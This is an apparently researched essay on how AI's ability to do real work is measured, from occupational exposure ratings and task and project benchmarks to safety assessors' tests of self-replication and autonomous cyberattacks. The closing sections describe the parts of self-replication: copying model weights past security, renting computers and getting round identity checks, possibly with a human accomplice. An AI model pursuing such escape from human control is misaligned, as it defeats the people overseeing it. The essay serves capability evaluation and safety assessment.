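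The human and machine ratings also agree less than they seem to. For direct exposure, GPT-4 and the human raters in Eloundou and colleagues' study gave the same answer for about 81% of tasks, but the correlation was only 0.22. Most of the agreement was on tasks that neither rated as directly exposed. GPT-4 rated 13.5% of tasks as directly exposed, and if the human raters had picked 13.5% at random, the two would still have agreed about 77% of the time.

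### What raters have to guess

The OECD project that Elliott described tried giving experts fuller descriptions of work. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* reports a July 2022 pilot in which 12 computer scientists judged 13 tasks from German and American occupational exams, in fields such as nursing, metalwork and cosmetology. They rated their confidence that AI could carry out each task, from 0% to 100%. The average rating for each task ranged from 10% to 92%. At least seven experts agreed that AI could do four of the tasks and could not do five others, but there was no such majority on the remaining four. One expert's average over all the tasks was 30% and another's was 73%.

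The experts disagreed partly about what the tasks involved. One task was to make a three-dimensional computer model of a part, but the description didn't specify whether the part was from a cup or a car. The description of chemical waving, a hairdressing task, left out the type of hair, which affects how long the product has to stay on. Some experts looked up the missing context online. The experts also had to decide whether to imagine a general-purpose system or an expensive one built only for that task.

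Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings. Average confidence was 35% for a manicure, which was described briefly, and 19% for chemical waving, which was described in full. A short description may leave out difficulties, although Kalamova notes that a manicure may simply be easier and safer.

In September 2022, the project tried something closer to the full four-step method. For nine of the tasks, experts compared AI's level on several skills (which the survey called capabilities) with the level people need. They found the skill categories vague and the scales confusing. For example, the reference task for generating language was about retrieving information. Some experts weren't sure whether to rate AI's skill in general or only in that task.

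The project then calculated the share of skills on which AI met the human requirement. With this measure, as with the formula in synthetic validity, strength in some skills can hide the lack of another. The results didn't fully match the experts' direct ratings of the same tasks. Both rounds took place before ChatGPT, so the ratings are out of date. But the problem of incomplete descriptions affects newer studies too, because an O*NET task statement is usually a single sentence.

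Mouchel and colleagues found that adding context lowered the average rating their seven models gave to tasks from 0.465 to 0.311. This fits the suspicion that short descriptions make tasks look easier. However, the added material also included an instruction to base each rating on the most time-consuming part of the task, which may explain some of the drop.

### Producing work and judging it

An exposure score doesn't show what a person would still have to do. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, therefore had a language model score 19,265 O*NET tasks on whether a leading AI system with ordinary tools could do them to a professional standard. The model also scored how much of each task is execution (producing something) rather than evaluation (judging whether something is right). For example, writing a refund reply is execution, and checking whether the reply is fit to send is evaluation.

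Both kinds of work can be within AI's reach. Among occupations with high scores for AI capability, insurance underwriters do a lot of evaluation, and programmers do more execution. Gan assumes that people will have to keep part of the evaluation because somebody must take responsibility for the result. If *e* is the share of execution in a job, *s* is the human labour needed per unit of execution, and *r* is the share of evaluation that stays human, the human labour needed is

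*H* = *es* + (1 − *e*)*r*.

Suppose *s* starts at 1 and *r* is 0.5. If better AI lowers *s* by 10%, human labour falls by 7.5% in a job that is 60% execution, but by 5.7% in one that is 40% execution. Two jobs in which AI is equally capable could therefore lose different amounts of work. This calculation assumes that output stays fixed. The value of *r* is also an assumption about people's legal and organisational duties, which may vary between occupations.

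Gan also checked the execution scores by having four people rate 200 tasks from 0 to 100 without seeing the scores. Their ratings differed from one another by 24 points on average, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.52. Two language models that independently rated 500 tasks had a correlation of 0.99. Since people disagreed much more, the models' agreement doesn't mean that a task has one clear answer. Gan's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of the four people's ratings, and they predicted the ratings of any three people better than the fourth person's ratings did. That makes the scores a good summary of human opinion about execution, but this check didn't cover the scores for AI capability.

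### How far exposure measures agree

Different measures tend to rank occupations similarly. Among white-collar occupations, Gan's capability score has a correlation of 0.80 with the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.84 across 193 occupations between its own score and an older index that links AI's capabilities to O*NET abilities. These last two measures were built in similar ways from the same database, so they would agree somewhat even if both were wrong about AI.

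The choice of weights often has little effect on how occupations rank. When Gan weighted tasks equally, by importance, or by frequency, the execution scores correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the original ones. Changing the weights can move the returns clerk's score across a threshold, but most other occupations' scores change too, so the clerk may keep much the same rank. As with splitting tasks into subtasks, researchers can be more confident about which occupations score higher than about the scores themselves.

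The choice of rating model mainly affects how high the ratings are overall. Mouchel and colleagues used seven models to rate the same tasks, and the models' average ratings ranged from 0.205 to 0.369. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) compares three rating models on 17,866 tasks. Each pair of models agreed on whether a task passed an initial screen for 94% to 95% of the tasks, although individual occupations could still get different scores.

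The ranking of occupations can also change with the definition of exposure. One version of the index by Mouchel and colleagues had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the 2023 ratings when tasks that need more software got half credit, but 0.54 when only direct exposure counted. With half credit, the exposure score for court reporters fell from 0.96 in the 2023 ratings to 0.21 in that version, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

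### Whether exposure predicts use and employment

Across 756 occupations, the 2023 ratings have a correlation of 0.64 with a measure of use that Anthropic built from conversations with Claude, and the best version of the newer index reaches 0.69. These correlations are not an independent check on the ratings, because Anthropic counts use of Claude for a task only if Eloundou and colleagues gave the task at least 0.5. A task they rated 0 has no recorded use in this measure, however often people use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) makes the same objection to treating such a measure as independent evidence of adoption.

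A harder test uses only the tasks that pass this filter and measures how well the ratings rank tasks with recorded use above those without. The 2023 ratings score 0.54 on the measure used for the ADeLe predictors, where guessing scores 0.5. The newer ratings score 0.64 to 0.67, which still leaves many mistakes.

Use and exposure also measure different things. Mouchel and colleagues found that their combined models gave a rating of 0 to 12% of the tasks with recorded use. Many of these tasks include some drafting or record-keeping, which people hand to Claude, but consist mostly of other work. Low use may mean that workers prefer another AI product or that their employer hasn't approved one.

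The employment evidence is even harder to interpret. Gan compared white-collar occupations, adjusting for how much execution and routine work they involve. An exposure score 0.1 higher on the 2023 ratings went with annual employment growth about 0.6 percentage points slower in 2016–2019, 0.4 points slower in 2019–2022 and 0.9 points slower in 2022–2025. More exposed occupations were already growing more slowly before ChatGPT existed. The latest gap is significantly larger than the one during the pandemic, but not significantly larger than the pre-pandemic one.

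Execution-heavy occupations also grew more slowly in every period Gan examined from 2012 on, with no detectable change in the pattern after 2022. From 2019 to 2025, most of that difference was between broad families of occupations, such as office support and management. Within families, neither execution nor AI capability had a statistically significant relation to employment growth. Education, regulation and long-run demand also differ between families, so any of them might explain the pattern.

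Studies of young workers find clearer changes. Gan cites work by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to others after late 2022. In their August 2026 update, the gap was 19%. Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at firms that had advertised for staff to integrate generative AI. Junior employment at these firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, mainly because they hired fewer people. But Lambert and Schindler found that people can often do exposed jobs from home. When they included both factors, the relation between AI exposure and hiring weakened sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

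### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Even if the ratings were perfect, a firm might not be able to hand the exposed tasks over to AI. Garicano, Li and Wu argue that a job is a bundle of tasks, and that AI's effect on the job depends on the cost of separating one task from the rest. When that cost is low, which they call a weak bundle, AI takes over the task and the human job narrows. In a strong bundle, separation is costly, so AI helps with part of the work but a person still provides the whole service.

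Silicon Continent lists three things that strengthen a bundle of tasks. Firms may not know in advance which tasks a customer will need. Doing one task may also help with another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. And when several contributors produce one result, it can be hard to tell who caused a mistake, so clients and regulators want one person responsible for all of it.

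Wu studied a Chinese customer-service firm that had used a specialised AI model for two years. The firm still needed people to recognise what customers left unsaid and to stop conversations from becoming public scandals. A manager said separating this work from routine questions would require constant switching between AI and staff.

This is a strong objection to adding up exposed tasks as if a firm could remove them one by one. But the burden of switching protects jobs less as AI improves, because it exists only while AI does the delicate cases badly. A system that handled both kinds of case well could take over the whole bundle. The need to hold somebody responsible wouldn't disappear in the same way, since a company can't dismiss or sue an AI system as it can a person.

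Travel agents' work included both weak and strong bundles of tasks. Online booking separated searching and ticketing from the rest of their work, and employment fell to more than 60% below its dot-com boom peak. The agents who remained moved towards planning expensive trips, and average weekly pay at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

Firms can also change which tasks they group into a job. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) describes research in which AI splits and recombines jobs even when it doesn't fully automate any task. In the chaining model of Demirer and colleagues, AI can make broader jobs cheaper, because a worker needs only enough skill to check the end of each chain of tasks.

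People in the same exposed occupation may therefore fare differently. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models what happens when AI takes over information-processing tasks. Office workers who were best at those tasks tend to leave and earn less, while colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating work spend more time on what they do well and earn more. These are projections from a model that holds the price of each occupation's output fixed. Freund and Mann recommend reading exposure as a "potential for change", since the score alone doesn't show whether a worker's pay will rise or fall.

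Eloundou and colleagues intended something similar. They defined exposure as a proxy for economic impact, without distinguishing between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, and did not predict when firms would adopt it. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans defends exposure measures on these grounds, as a guide to where to look. To turn a score into a forecast, he would also ask which tasks are exposed, what expertise the remaining work needs, whether workers can use the freed time to do that work better, whether firms will redesign the job, how much demand will grow, and what the data leave out.

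Demand can reverse a forecast even when everyone agrees about what AI can do. The hours of human work a service needs equal the amount sold multiplied by the human hours per unit. If AI cuts the time a lawyer spends on each case by 90%, law firms need ten times as many cases to keep the same number of lawyers busy. Cheaper advice might bring in many people who now go without a lawyer, though a tenfold rise is a lot to expect. The returns clerk's prospects are worse, because customers won't send back twice as many kettles when each refund takes half as long.

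## Comparing task scores with results on whole projects

Exposure ratings record what people or language models expect AI to be able to do. Researchers can instead give AI the tasks and have professionals judge the results, or give it a whole project and ask whether a client would accept the work. Two benchmarks from 2025 took these approaches. In their first results, the best system on the task benchmark matched or beat a professional's work almost half the time, while the best system on the project benchmark completed only one project in 40.

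### Testing tasks

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, the researchers looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. They had GPT-4o label every O*NET task as digital or not, and counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting for relevance, importance and frequency.

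Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, modelled on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the work a professional produced in response. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to look up the relevant international standards online and then prepare a quote from a price list. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

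Experts in the occupation score a system by comparing its output with the professional's, without knowing which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour. The blinding isn't perfect. Grok's output, for example, occasionally mentioned Grok by name. Experts also differ in taste, and pairs of experts agreed on 71% of comparisons.

At launch, the best system was Claude Opus 4.1. Experts rated its output as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%, and the older GPT-4o had 12.5%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% outright wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham.

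These scores cover only part of each occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues left out manual work and tasks that depend on proprietary software, personal data, a lot of tacit knowledge or communicating with other people. Each request also contains the full context, so the system doesn't have to notice that a task needs doing or ask the client what she wants. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context.

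A win rate also overstates how much time a professional would save. Suppose she lets AI try a task once, checks the result, and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough. If *M* is the time AI takes, *R* the time she needs for checking, *H* the time she would need for the task and *w* the win rate, her expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

For GPT-5, *M* was about 4.5 minutes, *R* was 109 and *H* was 404, so the total was about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced its output 90 times as fast as the professional, but she saved only 11% of her time. If *w* rose to 74% and nothing else changed, she would need about 220 minutes, half of it spent checking.

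This calculation treats all failures alike. Other experts reviewed the GPT-5 outputs that had lost, and most often judged them acceptable but weaker than the professional's work. They rated about 29% of the losing outputs as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, for reasons such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. The catastrophic outputs were nearly 2% of all GPT-5's outputs, and could cost some businesses more than they save on the rest.

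### Testing whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that people had already sold, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project includes the brief, any files needed for the work, and the finished work the professional delivered. In one, the professional worked from photographs to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features. The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, although the medians were much lower, at 11.5 hours and $200.

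In this end-to-end test, the AI system gets the brief and files and has to return the finished work. Three evaluators decide by majority whether it fulfils the brief as well as the professional's work does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

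Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about as often.

A project in this benchmark still covers only part of a freelancer's job. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work and work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see results. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether AI could win the commission, agree the brief or respond to a client who changes her mind. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

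At launch, the best system, an agent called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. GPT-5 completed 1.7%. By mid-2026 the best score had risen to 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives the best score in July as 16.1%, which is higher by less than one project.

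Part of this rise may come from better working conditions for the systems. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. In the mid-2026 tests, systems had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. But better conditions alone weren't enough, since Claude Opus 4.5 already had much more time and software than the first systems and scored only about 4%.

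### Why the two sets of scores differ

The two benchmarks differ in several ways besides testing tasks versus whole projects, so their results don't by themselves show that AI can do tasks but can't put them together.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Professionals wrote tasks modelled on their jobs | Freelancers supplied projects they had completed |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
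| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Standard | Better than or equal to the professional's work | As good as the professional's work, and acceptable to a client |
| Time per judgement | Over an hour | 11 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |

The last two rows rule out the explanation that researchers tested better models on GDPval. They also make it unlikely that length alone explains the difference in scores. A project takes people about four times as long as a GDPval task. If a project were like four such tasks in a row, with independent errors, GPT-5 would complete 0.39⁴, or 2.3%, of projects, which is close to its actual score. But GPT-5.2 would complete 0.71⁴, or 25%, ten times its actual share. Even if only its outright wins counted (50% of comparisons), it would complete 6%.

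Results within the Remote Labor Index also suggest that something other than length matters. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people and found that AI's success rate was flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Current models failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. On GDPval, however, win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. So adding steps may well make a given project harder for AI, but across such varied work, the kind of project matters more than its length.

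A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, fits this pattern. Its tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law take people only about two hours, yet the top score in February 2026 was 30%, far below the top score on GDPval. In APEX-Agents, the AI has to find the relevant documents among files from unrelated projects, whereas GDPval supplies only what the task needs. But the APEX-Agents developers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so the messy files may not be the main reason for the lower scores.

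The type of output probably explains a good deal of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. AI is generally weaker with images, sound and video than with text, and Mazeika and colleagues chose projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening. The software also matters, because Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux computers that the systems used, so the systems had to use less capable free programs. In one early setup, the systems relied on a separate video generator that often garbled written text, which lowered their scores.

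The acceptance standard is a less likely cause, because adequate work that is clearly worse than the professional's fails in both benchmarks. If GDPval had counted all usable work as a success, GPT-5 would have scored much higher than 39%, since experts considered most of its losing outputs usable.

The Remote Labor Index reports why evaluators rejected work, which is more direct evidence about whether AI fails at the parts of a project or at combining them. At launch, 45.6% of AI's work was of poor quality, 35.7% was incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies between files. Some work had more than one fault. If a house looks different from one view to the next, the AI has failed at combining the parts, because each picture might pass on its own. A childish drawing or a file that won't open would fail a test of that step alone. Most of the early failures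 therefore look like missing skills, although a system may also leave work incomplete because it has lost track of the brief.

### Whether tests for one occupation predict better

If general scores don't predict results on real work, tests written for a particular occupation might do better. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of test in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*. They had a language model play a worker in each occupation, and an interviewer asked it for an example of a chatbot request that had saved time on a task. The interviewer first asked for a request that had saved 90–100% of the time the task took, then lowered the figure until a second model judged the request realistic and possible to answer. The researchers collected 50 such requests for each of 43 GDPval occupations, gave them to ten models, and had a language model judge the answers.

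The resulting ranking of the models correlated with their GDPval ranking for the same occupation at 0.67 on average. In most comparisons, the new benchmarks predicted GDPval results at least as well as existing general benchmarks did, although only seven of nine comparisons were statistically significant. The requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, so a shop could afford to build such a test for its own jobs. Wan and colleagues estimate, without much confidence, that GDPval's tasks cost over $500,000.

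But the comparison covers only ten models, and their ranking changed little from one kind of work to another. Rankings on 20 randomly chosen work activities had an average correlation of 0.86 with rankings on 20 others. A test for one occupation may therefore predict GDPval results mainly because it measures general ability. Zhu points out that Wan and colleagues compared their tests with other single benchmarks, and that an index combining many benchmarks would be harder to outperform. A correlation between rankings also doesn't show how often any of the models succeeds.

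The researchers also tried a method halfway between rating a task and testing it. A simulated worker lists the steps of the task and the minutes each one takes, reads a chatbot's actual answer to a sample request, and estimates the time saved at each step. For a restaurant host who takes reservations, an ordinary rating estimated that AI could do 80–100% of the task. The step-by-step method estimated a time saving of 0–25%, partly because a chatbot not connected to the restaurant's systems can't update the waiting list or call people when a table is free.

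Using a simulated worker's time estimates, 46.6% of occupations had at least half their tasks where AI would save a quarter of the time or more, compared with 68.7% using ordinary ratings. These figures aren't measurements, because the simulated worker is a language model guessing how long things take. The lower figure suggests that some ratings leave out steps that become obvious once somebody writes them down.

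### When an automatic judge replaces the client

Expert evaluators are expensive, so developers would like AI to grade the work. On GDPval, an automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built a more elaborate judge, an agent that opens both pieces of work in real applications and inspects them. The researchers adjusted its threshold until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the evaluators' 3.3%, then tried it on two newer models.

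| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the systems in nearly the right order (a correlation of 0.90), but an employer who relied on it would expect two or three times as much acceptable work as the systems could deliver. One project asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, along with the 3D model behind them. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface detail. A judge has to open the 3D model and inspect it to notice this, and AI is still poor at operating 3D modeling software.

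The setup of the newer tests may have made the problem worse. Each system revised its work until an AI critic approved it, which could remove the faults an AI judge detects and leave those only a person would see. The researchers could check this by also running the same models without the critic and comparing how much the judge overestimates them in each case.

Automatic marking is a particular risk for the four-step method because assessors usually get their evidence on each skill from tests that a program can mark. If the program accepts a flawed 3D model, the assessor will credit the system with a skill it lacks, and nobody will notice the mistake until a client opens the file.

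### A researcher's own job

People can also test whether AI can do their job by trying to hand their work over to it. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher picked three pieces of real work from the institute and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get AI to do it. The researcher judged each result by whether they would use it.

| Work | Result in February 2026 | Researcher's forecast of an even chance of success |
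|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website of an economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data | So many small errors that starting again was easier | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Transfer a finished article to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The third piece of work is the most instructive because it is mostly tedious copying and takes the researcher about two hours. A job analyst might list it as "publish the article" and give care as the most demanding skill it requires. One AI agent couldn't copy the whole text and began reading it from screenshots, one screen at a time. Another hovered over the button that would have sent a faulty version to more than ten thousand subscribers. Epoch AI cites a METR finding that time horizons for visual computer work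 are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, so good results on programming tasks would have been a poor guide to how agents would do on this work.

The article failed in a different way. The researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments over two rounds, and it added the missing graphs and links. But new problems appeared, and the text remained stilted and inaccurate in many places. GDPval doesn't test this kind of exchange because a system gets one request and returns one answer.

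The researcher chose the trial's three tasks to be difficult, and newer systems might do better on them. Someone more skilled at directing AI might also have got better results from the same systems. Still, the researcher doesn't expect to lose the job even when AI can do all three tasks, because the work would shift to whatever AI still does badly. If AI wrote better questions for the institute's podcast, for example, staff would concentrate on understanding the guest's answers and asking good follow-up questions. A list of today's tasks can't include work that becomes important only after AI takes over something else.

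### From more code to more software

People who already use AI at work mostly use it for part of a task, according to polling described in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). Even if AI greatly speeds up one part, the finished output may grow slowly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (research described by MIT Sloan, September 2026).

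A simple calculation shows how both figures could be true. Suppose that writing code takes a share *f* of the work behind a release, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/2.8).

This equals 1.3 when *f* is about 0.36. So a team that spends just over a third of its time writing code, and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing and testing, would release 30% more software. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could release only 56% more unless the other work got faster too.

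Programmers may also be making smaller changes or starting projects that they never finish. Colleagues may reject some of the extra code when they review it, and larger projects may not have been released yet. Whichever explanation is right, an employer who measured AI's contribution in lines of code or completed changes would greatly overestimate how much more software customers were getting.

### Scoring the same projects both ways

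None of these comparisons shows how much performance drops when a system has to do a whole project instead of separate steps, because each one also changes the work, the tools or the evaluators. To measure that drop, researchers would have to test the same systems on the same projects both ways. For the earbuds project, one step might be building the 3D model and another animating a feature. In one test, the system would do each step separately, starting from a professional's correct version of everything before it. In the other, it would do the whole project with only the brief and the original files. Both tests would use the same tools, total budget, evaluators and standard.

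Each project would then have one of four results.

| | Client would accept the whole | Client would reject the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Every step passes | The method predicts correctly | The system can do the parts but can't plan or combine them, or the list of steps is incomplete |
| At least one step fails | The system found another route or repaired the fault | The system lacks a skill the project needs |

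The researchers would need several attempts at each project in both conditions to compare success rates, because single attempts can differ by chance. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of passing all the steps and also a 70% chance of completing the whole project. Combining the steps doesn't lower its success rate, but with one attempt in each condition, the two results would still differ on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, of projects.

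Freelancers would also have to supply their intermediate files, since the Remote Labor Index collected only the brief, the inputs and the finished work. Evaluation would be slow but possible. At the original pace of 11.4 minutes per judgement, three evaluators would need about 137 hours combined to judge one attempt at each of the 240 whole projects. Judging five steps per project as well would bring the total to about 820 hours, if each step took as long to judge as a whole project.

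If success rates on the steps and on whole projects were nearly equal, an assessor could estimate results on similar projects from tests of their steps, and developers could improve those results by strengthening the weakest skills. If systems often passed every step but failed the whole project, better scores on separate skills would help little, and an employer would have to test AI on complete projects before relying on it.

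## Use in assessing dangerous capabilities and automated AI research

An employer can eventually test whether AI can handle refunds by letting it handle some, but safety assessors often can't test dangerous capabilities this way. Nobody should let an AI system try to spread copies of itself beyond human control, or help a novice make a dangerous virus, to find out whether it can. So assessors list the steps needed to produce the harmful result and test those steps, or harmless imitations of them, in a closed setting.

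An attacker who can keep trying can use a less reliable system than a shop can, because the attacker needs to succeed only once, while the shop needs nearly every refund to be right. A shop would reject a system that succeeds on 5% of attempts, but that system would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success in 14 independent attempts.

### Ruling a danger out or in

Assessors use these tests to argue that a system can or can't produce a harmful result. They conclude that it can't if it is unable to do a step the result requires, and that it can if it is able to do every step on the list.

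The rule-out argument is logically valid, because a system that can't do a necessary step can't do the whole job. The assessor doesn't need a complete list of steps, since one such step is enough. The rule-in argument isn't valid, because the list may leave something out and a system that passes every step separately may fail when it has to do them all. A pass on every step is still a good reason for concern, and a cautious developer might restrict the system without waiting for proof.

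The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, used this reasoning in RepliBench, its 2025 benchmark of self-replication. AISI divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources such as money, getting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the developer's computers, installing a copy elsewhere, and keeping that copy running for a long time. It wrote 86 tasks in 20 families to test these parts and gave them to five models. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass companies' identity checks on customers and to set up lasting copies. AISI concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time.

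The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. This is a generous measure, because a model that succeeds on only 6.7% of attempts has a 50% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. A system with that success rate on each of the four parts would complete all four on the first attempt about once in 50,000 tries. With ten attempts at each part, it would complete all four about 6% of the time. Some parts may allow only one attempt, since a failed theft of the weights could alert the developer.

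### How a rule-out can fail

A system may not need to pass an identity check to replicate itself. Such checks stop it only if every way of getting computers involves one, and an assessor can't list every way. AISI's conclusion about the five models was therefore stronger for the routes it had tested than for self-replication in general.

Someone or something else may also supply the missing step. A human accomplice could pass the identity check for the system, and AISI warned that human help might be enough to make self-replication possible. The capability claim is then narrower, that the system can replicate with an accomplice, but it is still alarming.

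A system may also fail a task because the assessor did not draw out its best performance, a problem known as poor elicitation. In its tests of single cybersecurity skills, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit and its simple agent software understate what models can do. Six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within the limit. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit, which suggests that its failures under the limit came from having too few tokens rather than from lacking the skill.

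A newer model can overturn a conclusion that AI can't do something, sometimes within weeks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a network that includes industrial equipment. By May, a later version of the same model completed it in three of ten attempts. Such conclusions should therefore come with a date.

How confidently assessors can rule out a capability also depends on the number of attempts. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, and an attacker with that rate would probably succeed within three tries. Assessors can make their conclusion more reliable by giving the system more help than a real attacker would have. If the system still fails at a necessary step with expert hints, better software and a large budget, a small improvement in any one of these is less likely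 to overturn the conclusion.

### Steps completed and attacks completed

AISI also tests whether models can carry out whole attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In one range, The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a company's network and has to take it over completely. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that AISI built the range because even expert-level tests of single skills don't show whether a model can combine dozens of steps across several machines.

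In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. The figures for GPT-5.5 come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |

An average of 22 steps, about two-thirds of the way, could come from a model that sometimes finishes or from one that always stops partway. Mythos Preview finished three of its ten runs, and those three account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps. The other seven runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 managed.

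Step counts are most useful for comparing models that never finish, because they can show progress while the number of completions is still zero. A full completion is much stronger evidence of danger because it shows directly that the model can combine the steps, at least on that network. But ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often the model can finish. Three completions in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. In May, AISI reported six completions in ten for the newer version of Mythos Preview and three in ten for GPT-5.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

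An assessor can't tell from either number why a run stopped. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a model may lack the cybersecurity skill for a particular step, or may be unable to follow a long plan. One open-weight model, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. To find out why, an assessor could test the next step on its own, then start the model from the point just after that step. If the model passes the step alone and also stalls at other steps when many steps have come before, planning is more likely the problem.

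A run that stops early also leaves the later steps untested. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-network part of Cooling Tower and never reached the industrial equipment, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking such equipment.

Models can also rank differently on tests of single skills and tests of whole attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's single-skill tasks, but on the range The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5. The single-skill scores alone would have led readers to overestimate how far DeepSeek's model could get in a long attack. However, AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than single-skill tasks.

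### An attack with no list of steps

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, simulates a company with stronger defences and has no planted route for the models to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models received only an objective. There were no predefined steps, so the models couldn't be scored on how many they completed. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

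AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Results on the older range, The Last Ones, wouldn't have reliably predicted success either. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in tests that The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes, but it never solved Zero Energy. Success at a whole attack is better evidence than success at its parts, but it still may not carry over to a harder target.

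A configuration mistake in the range also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. An assessor who had listed breaking into the outer machines as a necessary first step, and found that a model couldn't do it, would have ruled out an attack that was possible. Because of the mistake, the results don't show whether the models could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions, outside and inside, in the next version.

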